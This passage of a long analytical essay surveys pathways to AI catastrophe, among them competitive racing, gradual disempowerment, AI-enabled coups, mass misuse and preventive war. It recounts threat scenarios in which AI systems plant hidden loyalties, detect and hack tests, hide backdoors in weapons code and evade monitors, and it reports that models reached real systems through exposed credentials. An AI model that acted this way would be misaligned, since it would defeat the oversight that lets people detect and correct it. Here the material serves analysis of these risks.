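This would remove part of the reward for cutting corners, because a rival that rushed to build an unsafe model might not be allowed to sell it. But companies could keep racing internally, because a developer could still use a blocked model to build the next one.

Critics can also argue that calls for pacing protect incumbents. A company near the front might welcome a rule that holds every developer at its current level, and compulsory testing takes a bigger share of a start-up's budget than of Google's. Amodei's threshold would exempt small models, and Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary costs. That helps companies that don't aim to reach the frontier, but a newcomer that does would still have to pay for testing before it had much revenue.

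Whether the charge is fair depends on the rule. A ceiling on capability stops the leader first and lets followers catch up until they reach it, so it would shrink an incumbent's lead. An expensive licence would do the opposite. One way to judge a company's sincerity is to see whether it accepts rules that cost it more than they cost its rivals. Anthropic's old commitment to pause was a rule of that kind, and Anthropic dropped it. (None of this affects how dangerous AI is. A self-interested warning can still be true.)

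### The White House Accord

The companies' main joint commitment to the US government is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. (The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence".) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

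These deadlines require work from the companies, but they don't limit how fast anyone can train a model, how much research a company can hand over to AI, or when it can release a product. All six companies are American, so the deadlines also don't address the fear that China would use a slowdown to catch up.

The Accord could still make restraint easier, because credible auditors could give companies some of the evidence about their rivals that Anthropic's commitments require. Whether they can depends on what they are allowed to inspect and publish. The harder test will be whether a company delays a finished model when an auditor has found a serious fault in it and a competitor is about to release its own.

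## Can humans lose control without any AI system seizing it?

People might lose control of the future even if every AI system did roughly what its owner asked, because competing owners could hand more control to AI than any of them wanted to. Auditors, who look for faults in particular companies and their models, might miss this.

### The Production Web

The best-known story of this kind is the Production Web, a slow takeover scenario from Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021).

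In one scenario, several companies sell software that analyzes a firm's finances and staff and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their job, and firms that keep people in charge fall behind. The most automated firms close deals fastest, so they trade more and more with one another. Eventually mines, builders, power companies and robot factories supply each other and no longer need anything from outside their group.

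For a long time this looks like good news, because workers leave with generous payoffs and goods become very cheap. Antitrust law judges firms largely by whether consumers are worse off, so nobody can show harm in court. Even board members can't tell whether their firms are serving people or just keeping them quiet. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, it is too late, and the scenario ends like the flash economy, with farmland, water and oxygen running out.

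Critch tells several versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, governments do demand detailed reports from the firms, but countries with looser rules attract more of them and boom, so the strict countries relax their rules or decline. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that reaches its outcome whoever carries out the steps, and despite interference with any one participant. A group of friends walking to a restaurant works the same way. Anyone who wanders off soon catches up, and it doesn't matter who is in front. It may even be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one person to leave it. Likewise, shutting down one automated firm would achieve little, because its rivals would take over its business. Critch therefore wants to reduce the competitive pressure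 as well as align individual systems.

One reader of the post argued that it assumes markets are more efficient than they are. Large firms can survive for years without adopting the best methods, and customers may revolt. Both would slow the scenario and give people more time to interrupt it.

### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, who wrote the whimper and patching scenarios, raised a more basic problem in the comments. He argued that competition explains why firms produce a great deal, but not why nobody gets to enjoy what they produce. A firm whose AI really served its shareholders could automate just as completely, join the same trading network and invest just as heavily as any other. It would differ only in using the proceeds to secure what its shareholders need, such as air and food.

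An aligned AI chief executive would also foresee the disaster and warn the board. Its counterparts at other firms would have the same reason to warn theirs, and all of them would favor a deal.

Christiano thought that looking after people would cost a firm very little. Suppose the average firm reinvests 99 percent of its income, and one firm reinvests 95 percent and spends the rest on people. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, then by the time the economy is 10,000 times as large, the generous firm's share has fallen by only about a third. (Christiano's own rough figure was a half.) The 5 percent it spends on people would by then be more than 300 times its entire starting income.

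So the story depends on misalignment as well as competition. Competition might still explain why firms gave badly aligned systems so much freedom. Another participant in the discussion added that a few governments are strong enough to force companies to slow down, and that honest AI advisers would warn those governments' leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else.

### Critch's answer

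Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his account, the AI chief executive at first checks in with the board regularly. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every company's board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement.

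Small departures can add up. If each of 10,000 successive decisions preserves 99.99 percent of what people care about, about 37 percent is left at the end. This assumes that the errors compound and that nobody corrects them.

Christiano considers an AI clearly misaligned if it keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board really wants. The two men were partly using the word "misaligned" differently. The board intended each step but not the result, so the case is hard to classify under any definition based on what users intend.

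One of the two remaining substantive disagreements is about how much work it takes to keep an AI aligned. If a small team could check the chief executive's decisions in a couple of days, the system was nearly aligned, and competition caused the harm by ruling out even that short delay. If checking took as much effort as building the system, nobody had solved alignment in the first place.

The other question is whether a firm gains much by not caring about people. Critch thought that groups that want only growth would cooperate easily with each other, and that everyone else would end up copying them or investing in them. Christiano asked for an example, and asked why an American widget maker would share its methods with a Chinese one when it could sell them. Critch suggested that monopolies that bargain quickly might charge each other less when both would gain. But firms that care about people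 could make that deal too, so Christiano has the stronger argument on this point.

His objection protects shareholders, though. Someone who owns no shares and lives by working has no aligned firm to rely on.

### What institutions need from people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) begins by giving two reasons why institutions serve people. People steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and institutions can't function without people's work, taxes and cooperation. The second reason is easy to overlook because institutions have needed people in every society so far.

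In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. People earn money by being useful, and their spending gives firms a reason to supply what they want. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, workers moved to others, but AI might take over those as well. Firms could copy it cheaply, without paying a minimum wage or social security contributions. People who expected AI to take over their work would have less reason to spend years learning a skill, which would make firms need AI even more.

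Wages may be a poor warning sign that people are losing control. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. After that, people might still live well on investments or government payments but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In a worse scenario, AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

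Governments need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them, and a state that lived on taxes from AI companies might also become less responsive. Its security forces would no longer include people who could refuse an order. Elections could continue, but politicians would ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. Oil revenue doesn't always weaken democracy, though. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can outlast some of the dependence on citizens that helped to create them.

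The argument about culture is more speculative. A belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to die out with them, which limits how harmful a lasting ideology can be. But AI systems could create and spread ideas without depending on human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a volatile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Conversations with Sydney spread through social media and the news into the training data of later models, and users could bring out similar behaviour in other companies' systems with a few lines of text. The harm was small, and people did most of the spreading.

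Losses of control in one area can worsen losses in others. Suppose the government taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income. Nobody goes hungry, but everyone now relies on a state that no longer needs them. The companies can also spend some of their profits lobbying for fewer limits on automation.

The pathway rests on three main assumptions:

- Substitution. AI becomes a cheaper or better alternative to people in nearly all the roles that matter, including governing and companionship. People who kept some indispensable role would keep some bargaining power.
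- Adoption under competition. Firms and states that keep people in charge lose ground to those that don't. This is weaker wherever the law requires a human decision and every competitor has to obey it.
- Weak collective response. People don't notice what is happening, or can't agree to stop it, until they have lost the means. A country that acted alone might protect its citizens' influence at home and lose its own influence abroad.

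The third assumption has to hold permanently. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people delegate decisions all the time and can still change the rules later. Dependence on AI becomes permanent disempowerment only if people also lose every realistic way to restore their influence.

### What if everyone had an aligned AI?

Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough. Critics doubt this for much the same reason that Christiano doubted the Production Web. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the risk much less convincing without misalignment, and guesses that a catastrophe in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as one caused by misalignment or extreme concentration of power. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one commenter thought the disagreement was probably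 about whether people would lose power even if everyone had an AI that represented them, rather than about whether everyone would get one.

While voters, workers and soldiers are still needed, aligned assistants could warn them what was coming and help them organise. Once people had nothing left to bargain with, the assistants could still give excellent advice but couldn't make anyone follow it. Many AI systems would also work for organisations rather than individuals. A ministry's AI, for example, could faithfully serve a ministry that cared more about its budget than about the public.

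But someone usually benefits when an organisation succeeds. If AI reliably obeys owners and officials, the most likely result may be that a few people hold enormous power, which is a different catastrophe from one in which no human is in control.

### Collapse after many small failures

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the economy and the state may work better than ever without serving people. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a gradual pathway in which they work worse and worse. In her accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms from many ordinary AI systems damage different parts of society, and damage in one part makes the others more fragile. Eventually, a shock that society could once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She contrasts this with a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by one superintelligent system.

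Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, household devices are easy to hack, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't organise a recovery. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

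Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, but Kasirzadeh argues that today's world is much more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Those connections explain how a crisis could spread, but not why it would be permanent. Most economies recovered from the pandemic, and global connections helped distribute the vaccines.

Competition also matters less in this pathway, because firms might automate carelessly, and harms accumulate, even without a close rival. The two gradual pathways would show different signs. Kasirzadeh's account would gain support if recoveries from blackouts and market crashes kept getting longer, while an economy that ran smoothly as people's role in it shrank would support the account by Kulveit and colleagues.

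### Wouldn't people fight back?

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both accounts leave out how societies react. He says that in these accounts feedback only makes things worse, and people slide towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects people to form opinions about AI, organise around those opinions and change how firms and governments use it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters won rules on AI after striking in 2023. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

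He also doubts that every country would go the same way. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government controls its companies more tightly. Other countries might become dependent on AI companies and defend them, so the conflict could be between groups of people rather than people and machines.

Jedlička calls the strongest form of this reaction a social singularity, in which people expect superintelligence and their response redirects its development before it arrives. The 2026 calls to pace AI development are at least a mild example of people acting on that expectation.

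This is a good objection to the assumption of a weak response, but the history is less encouraging than it looks. The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička acknowledges that their direct impact was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers. If AI could do the work, a strike would cost the employer little, so resistance has to come early. National differences help only if a cautious country can stay cautious while its rivals automate. Jedlička also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for years before a sudden revolt, and that a failed revolt might entrench the existing order. He doesn't estimate how likely any of this is.

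### Reliance on AI in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. They used an automated tool to rate whether each conversation could distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.

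Some users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and apparently sent the messages nearly unchanged. A few later regretted messages Claude had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me". In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. The models, the people who chose to leave feedback, or both may have changed.

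These rates are weak evidence about a society-wide loss of control. The study mostly measured potential harm within single conversations, because the researchers couldn't see what users believed or did afterwards. More importantly, personal reliance on AI is different from a loss of collective power. Someone who asks an AI about every decision could still have a job, a vote and a union, while someone who never uses AI could lose the influence that all three provide because employers and the government no longer needed people. Losing a skill also doesn't always mean losing power. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS.

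Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A company that trained its models to earn approval could therefore make disempowerment worse without intending to, and a competitor that refused to train this way might lose customers. This is how Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to amplify incentives that already work against people.

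### Does selection favour uncooperative AI?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) extends this reasoning to AI systems in general. Systems vary, and firms and armies copy the ones that succeed, so their traits spread. Hendrycks argues that competition will favour AI agents that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power, because selfish species usually do better than those that make sacrifices for other species.

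"Selfish" has a very broad meaning in this argument. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks, counts an AI that automates a job as selfish even if it has no concept of a human. Competition could easily favour this kind of selfishness. Saying that competition favours deceit is a much bigger step, because customers and armies have good reasons to avoid systems that deceive them, although they can act on those reasons only if they can detect the deceit.

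EleutherAI treats the question as open in its model of AI governability. The model divides the work AI does to build new AI into cooperative and uncooperative shares. Uncooperative work is work that developers would object to if they could see it clearly, and that tends to produce more of the same in later systems. EleutherAI's central estimate is that neither kind has an advantage in reproducing itself, partly because each could copy the other's methods. This may be too generous to cooperative work, since honest systems can't copy a method that consists of lying. But cooperative systems sometimes produce uncooperative successors by mistake, and the reverse rarely happens.

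A simplified version shows why that matters. Suppose a fraction k of cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative systems, and people detect and correct a fixed fraction c of all uncooperative production. If neither kind has an advantage, the uncooperative share eventually settles at

k(1 − c) / (c + k(1 − c)).

With k at 5 percent, this gives the middle column below. The outer columns assume that uncooperative systems reproduce themselves 30 percent less effectively or 30 percent more effectively.

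| Uncooperative production that people correct | 30% less effective | Equally effective | 30% more effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 12% | 31% | 65% |
| 30% | 7% | 10% | 19% |
| 50% | 4% | 5% | 6% |

Uncooperative systems can therefore take over completely without any advantage if nobody corrects them. If people correct half of what these systems produce, the systems can remain rare even with the advantage Hendrycks expects.

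The outcome is worse in EleutherAI's full model because uncooperative systems also work on evading detection. Their share starts at 5 percent and settles at about 25 percent on the central estimate, well above the 10 percent that EleutherAI treats as high risk. Any one of these changes would keep it below 10 percent: half as many accidents, a 30 percent reproductive disadvantage for uncooperative systems, about three times as much monitoring, or repairs about six times as fast. More accidents or a better growth strategy for uncooperative systems could lead to a full takeover.

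The 25 percent figure assumes that all misbehaviour carries over to later systems, which EleutherAI says isn't true today. If only a tenth carried over, the share would settle at around 1.5 percent. The model also doesn't measure human influence. A fully cooperative AI workforce could still take everyone's job, so a low share would ease concern about rebellious AI but not about the pathway Kulveit and colleagues describe.

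Developers would get some warning of a rising share, but it would be unreliable. In EleutherAI's simulations, 35 percent of futures end well. That figure is 60 percent among futures where observed misbehaviour is no higher than today's when AI contributes as much as people do to building new AI, and 29 percent among those where it is higher. But for every good future, there is a bad one in which observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of the good one's indefinitely.

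## When is the main danger people or states using AI that obeys them?

Solving misalignment would prevent both kinds of AI takeover, but people could still use obedient AI to stage a coup, release a disease or start a war. Reliable obedience may even make these pathways more likely. A general has more reason to attempt a coup with an AI he can trust than with one that might turn on him. Developers can train a system to refuse some orders, so the risk depends heavily on whose wishes they align it with and who can change that later.

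### Seizing power without followers

A coup normally depends on soldiers and officials who might refuse to cooperate. In Moscow in August 1991, special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed after three days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle.

The most obvious way to misuse obedient AI is to replace people who might refuse orders. A president whose army is mostly robots doesn't need soldiers' consent if the robots obey whoever heads the chain of command. He could buy the robots openly, citing cost or a foreign threat.

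AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, meaning that they appear to follow the law and their developer's published rules but serve one person. Developers use each system to help build the next, so somebody who plants a hidden loyalty in one generation may also gain control of later ones, along with influence over any army or ministry that installs them.

Finally, a small group could have exclusive access to the best systems. A few people at one company might have the equivalent of thousands of expert strategists, hackers and propagandists, while the officials who ought to stop them have only the public version.

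These routes need different kinds of deployment. Replacing soldiers requires robots and years of military purchasing, which a parliament can see and refuse to fund. A company can get exclusive access just by using its newest model internally before releasing it, as companies already do.

### A chief executive's quiet takeover

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025), a scenario published by the AI Futures Project, combines hidden loyalties with exclusive access. It borrows the company OpenBrain and its Agent systems from *AI 2027*, but here alignment works. In July 2027, OpenBrain's chief executive fears that the government will push him aside. He has private use of a version of Agent-3 that refuses no request and keeps no logs, and he asks it whether he could secretly make the company's AI loyal to him. Agent-3 replies that it could probably arrange this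 if somebody switched off certain monitors and gave it access to some databases and computing clusters.

In August, he tells a few compliant employees that he is investigating spies, and they give him the permissions he lacks. His copies of Agent-3 then train the company's models on corrupted data. The next system, Agent-4, seems to follow OpenBrain's rules but secretly serves him. The government soon sets up an oversight committee and takes away his special access, but he no longer needs it.

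Agent-4 passes the loyalty on to Agent-5. The government gives OpenBrain the computing power of its American rivals, supposedly to stay ahead of China. The rival chief executives are suspicious and have their own AIs test Agent-5, which recognises the tests and hacks the equipment. The Pentagon is wary too, so it asks only for simpler AI to run its weapons, but Agent-5 hides backdoors in the code. OpenBrain's chief executive never has to use them. He ends up ruling from behind an elected president, and the public, whose news feeds Agent-5 has been adjusting, admires him.

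Kastner states four assumptions:

- Developers can give AI the goals they intend.
- Checking what goals an AI has is harder, so nobody catches the plot.
- One company and one country have a commanding lead.
- The chief executive is hungry enough for power to take the opportunity.

Kastner admits that there is some tension between assuming that developers can give an AI the right goals and assuming that nobody can check what its goals are, since it is hard to be sure of giving an AI the right goals without a way to check. Both assumptions could still be true, because a training method might usually work even if nobody can examine the finished system and find a loyalty that somebody added on purpose.

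Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2 and 20 percent if AI itself doesn't take over. Seizures of power by small groups would add to this. These figures are guesses, and the overall chance also depends on how likely an AI takeover is. If the chance of an AI takeover is 50 percent, the overall chance of such a dictatorship is 1 to 10 percent. If better alignment cuts the chance of an AI takeover to 10 percent and changes nothing else, the overall chance of a dictatorship rises to between 1.8 and 18 percent.

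Kastner thinks that if alignment turned out to require a government-coordinated slowdown, officials would watch the company closely enough to make this sort of plot harder.

The plot depends on secrecy most heavily in August 2027. If every version of Agent-3 had refused to help, or if disabling a monitor had required approval from two independent teams, the plot would probably have failed then. The company's lead matters more in 2028, when a rival with an equally capable AI might have exposed Agent-5. The chief executive's character matters less than it seems to, because a head of state or a group of senior staff with the same access could do much the same.

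A plotter would also have to trust an AI whose goals he can't inspect. He couldn't tell whether it was loyal or using him until it was too late. Kastner hopes this might deter people, but it would deter only those who doubt that their engineers have made the AI loyal.

People in the industry have long worried about dictatorship. Kastner quotes an email in which Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, objected to a company structure "where you could become a dictator if you chose to." The email came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman.

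### Dangerous AI in many hands

A seizure of power is easiest when very few people have the most dangerous AI, while mass misuse is easiest when many do. Mass misuse also requires attackers to have an advantage over defenders, because both can use the same systems and people who want to prevent a massacre vastly outnumber those who want to commit one.

Some invented numbers show how these assumptions combine. Suppose a billion people have access to a capable system, and one in a hundred million of them would use it to try to kill huge numbers of people. That makes ten attackers. If each has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 percent. If AI raises each attacker's chance to 10 percent, the overall chance rises to 65 percent. Restricting access to a million people, even if they were chosen at random, would cut the 65 percent to about 0.1 percent.

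Restricting access to an AI system works only if attackers can't get a similar one elsewhere, and open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by months. Competition for users also gives companies a reason to release models sooner.

### AI-assisted cyberattacks in late 2026

Computer crime shows what can happen when AI that helps attackers spreads widely. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen a clear rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers didn't need to steal a frontier model. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how they combined automated hacking tools, which security testers had designed for their own work, with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers.

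Attackers' AI tools work fast, search exhaustively and learn immediately from their failures. But the NCSC found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that the tools gave them no really new abilities. Good security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The tools are fairly easy to detect because they are noisy, though later ones might not be.

NCSC officials expect attackers to benefit more in the short term. Dave Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, warned in September that defenders couldn't yet use AI as freely as attackers could (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In its annual review in November, the agency still expected defenders to keep a structural advantage, because they run the systems under attack and can monitor them, change them and decide what counts as normal behaviour. But it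 warned that this advantage is "not a given" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The agency also judged in the review that criminals were highly likely to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028.

The finding that attackers gained no new abilities may soon be out of date. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported on 1 December that two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no planted flaw. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability."

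All this is good evidence for the assumption about access, because attackers took up the new tools within months and cheap models were good enough for them. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI would help someone kill millions of people. An automated hacker can try thousands of approaches in an afternoon, while someone making a pathogen needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and may wait weeks to learn whether an experiment worked.

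Defending against a pathogen would also be harder than defending against a cyberattack. A company can repair its servers overnight, but vaccinating a country takes months, and governments can't control the air people breathe the way a company controls its network. Pathogens are hard to make, which lowers the biological risk, but the slow response raises it, so we can't estimate that risk by counting cyberattacks. A cyberattack on hospitals or power stations could kill people, but it would fall far short of a permanent catastrophe.

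### Striking before a rival wins

States have sometimes gone to war because they feared that a rival was about to become overwhelmingly powerful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race between the United States and China could lead to such a war. The paper's other two risks are that a state loses the race and that everybody loses control of AI.

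A state might attack even if it expected to gain nothing except its own survival. Let V be the value it places on its independence, p the chance that its rival will otherwise gain a decisive strategic advantage and end that independence, s the chance that an attack would prevent this, and C the cost of attacking. If a failed attack leaves the danger as it was, attacking is better than waiting when

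s × p × V > C.

With V set at 100, some illustrative attacks have these thresholds:

| Type of attack | Cost | Chance of success | The state attacks if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air strike on a few large data centres | 30 | 80% | 38% |
| The same strike when the data centres are dispersed | 30 | 50% | 60% |
| Strike that brings nuclear retaliation | 90 | 80% | Never |
| Covert cyberattack | 2 | 30% | 7% |

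A deal would be better for both states than a destructive war. But the rival would have to promise not to use its advantage once it had one, and by then nobody could make it keep the promise.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that either country would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, eliminating a rival's AI programme might be impossible, and a nuclear power seems unlikely to go to war with another over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state would be especially likely to take such a risk if a rival's AI were obviously improving itself very quickly. Evidence like METR's October findings about Anthropic could make a government nervous, although those findings fall far short of showing that an American takeover of the world is near.

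War could also begin without a deliberate decision to stop a rival's AI. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, so both sides might enter a confrontation expecting to win. One side might not know that a cyberattack had already compromised its forces. Automated weapons would leave leaders less time to think. A weaker nuclear state might even let AI make launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. An AI race would also make the existing dispute over Taiwan more dangerous, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

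The advantage doesn't have to be real for any of this to happen. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. A government that didn't believe him might still fire early in a crisis for fear of losing its weapons.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing to superintelligence. They also point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which is odd for a country in an all-out race. If American leaders insist that a race is under way, China may feel compelled to join it.

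### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter one another from trying to dominate the world with AI by threatening to sabotage any attempt. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Rivals would start with covert cyberattacks and move to physical attacks on data centres if those failed. To limit escalation, the paper calls for a clear ladder of responses and for data centres far from cities. It also calls for keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists.

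The proposal is based on a bleak view of how governments behave. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to lag behind a rival. A credible threat of sabotage would make that gamble less attractive by making it less likely to succeed.

One objection is that a state may not be able to tell when to attack. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, but sabotage has to happen before a rival gets decisive AI, and the crucial progress may take place inside a company's computers over a few weeks. A state that waits for proof might be too late, while one that acts on suspicion could attack ordinary research. The temptation to act early might be strong, since in the table a cheap cyberattack is worthwhile at a 7 percent chance of domination.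 If the other side will be attacked whether or not it seeks dominance, the threat gives it no reason to hold back.

Sabotage may also fail. Rendall and colleagues consider it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and report that analysts disagree. Destroying a data centre would not destroy the ideas behind a model or copies stored elsewhere. Physical attacks might do more damage, but would mean bombing a nuclear power. A government might therefore reasonably conclude that a rival threatening sabotage was bluffing.

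Supporters could reply that sabotage doesn't have to be decisive. A series of small delays might be enough to keep one state from getting far ahead, and a cyberattack has few drawbacks for the attacker as long as nobody escalates. But it is hard to know whether anybody would. In RAND's model of rivals who sabotage each other, repeated play made the competition worse.

### Remedies that work against each other

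Measures that block one of these pathways can open another. Merging all of a country's AI laboratories into one cautious project would end the race between them and leave fewer places where a terrorist could steal a model. It would also put one organisation in OpenBrain's position, with most of the computing power and no comparable organisation to check what it was doing.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan has a similar problem. He wanted the United States to build a healthy lead in AI and, if necessary, give up part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that China might start a war before the lead was secure, and that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States.

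Openness reverses these effects. If anyone can download the best model, no chief executive has exclusive access to it, and independent researchers can search it for hidden loyalties. But anyone who wants to kill on a huge scale can download it too. Publishing every capability finding ends the contest between laboratories in Gan's model, but in practice one of those findings could help somebody make a weapon.

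The table gives the likely direction of each effect, though none of them is certain.

| Measure | Race between developers | Seizure of power | Mass misuse | Preventive war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge a country's laboratories | Less at home, perhaps more abroad | Easier | Harder | More tempting if the project pulls ahead |
| Guard the models against theft | Bigger reward for winning | Easier if only a few insiders have access | Harder | More tempting if rivals can't catch up |
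| Hide how capable they are | Restraint is harder to sustain | Easier | Little effect | Less provocation, more miscalculation |
| Publish the models | Smaller reward for winning | Harder | Easier | Less fear of a monopoly |
| Let outsiders inspect training and internal use | Restraint is easier if rivals trust the results | Harder | Little effect | Could reassure a rival or alarm it |

Part of this conflict is avoidable. A terrorist or a foreign spy wants the model itself, but an investigator trying to catch Kastner's chief executive would need records showing what the company trained the model to do, who changed that training, and who used a version without monitoring. A company can guard the model closely and still open those records to outsiders. The choice between few developers and many is harder to avoid, because an inspector without a comparable AI may be unable to tell whether the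 most capable system is deceiving everyone.

### Are many AI systems safer than one?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss this choice in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, or how likely it is that a single superintelligence ends up dominant. The AI systems they consider have their own goals. Suppose each new system has a 10 percent chance of being aligned with humanity. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 percent chance of a good outcome, whereas if many survive, about 10 percent of them will be aligned. People might also influence the rest by joining coalitions, as small states do.

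On balance, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge that many systems would be safer. They recognise that this could be wrong if the systems kept fighting one another, because people might then die as bystanders.

The law of large numbers makes the aligned share predictable, but it doesn't make the share large enough to protect anybody. Suppose there are 100 equally powerful systems and people are safe only if the number of aligned ones reaches some critical mass. The result then depends on whether the systems fail independently or share the same flaws. Here are the chances that people are safe:

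| Aligned systems needed out of 100 | Independent failures | Even chance of independent or shared failure | All succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 54% | 10% |
| 10 | 55% | 32% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 5% | 10% |

A single system gives people a 10 percent chance in every row. A hundred independent systems are therefore much safer if five allies are enough, and much more dangerous if people need twenty. With these numbers, a hundred systems are safer than one as long as people need no more than 14 allies. If all the systems succeed or fail together, having a hundred makes no difference. The argument for many systems therefore holds only if failures are at least partly independent and the critical mass is not far above the usual share of aligned systems.

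In practice, AI models would probably share some of their failures. Copies of one model have the same flaws, so the 300,000 copies of Agent-4 in *AI 2027* offer no more protection than one. Companies use similar training methods and sometimes train on the answers of one another's models. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. But models from different companies behaved very differently in the race game that Pham and colleagues ran. Ten companies probably provide more protection than one, but not as much as ten independent attempts would.

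People may not get to choose how many systems survive. In a simple model by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, the leading AI permanently disables a rival if

attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far the rival's development trails the leader's. If an attack takes about 6 days to prepare, a defence takes 3 and the lag is 60, one system almost certainly wins. If the attack takes 30 days, the defence 3 and the lag 15, the chance of a single winner is only about 0.3 percent. Short lags therefore help to keep several systems in existence, even though close competition also gives their developers a reason to cut safety.

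When AI obeys people, the danger depends on its owners' goals rather than its own. Suppose each of 100 owners independently has a 10 percent chance of being malicious. A would-be dictator among them has to overpower the other 99, so having many owners offers good protection as long as nobody is far ahead. But if any owner could release a deadly pathogen that the others couldn't stop, everyone's safety would depend on all 100 being harmless. The chance of that is less than 0.003 percent, compared with 90 percent for a single owner. Wide access is therefore easier to justify for AI that helps with computer security than for AI that could help somebody start a pandemic. In computer security, the NCSC expects defenders to keep an advantage if they invest in it.

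## Which safety work does each set of assumptions call for?

Money and skilled researchers are limited, and a measure that blocks one pathway can open another. Choosing what to work on therefore requires judging which pathways are most likely, and experts disagree widely about that.

### What experts expect

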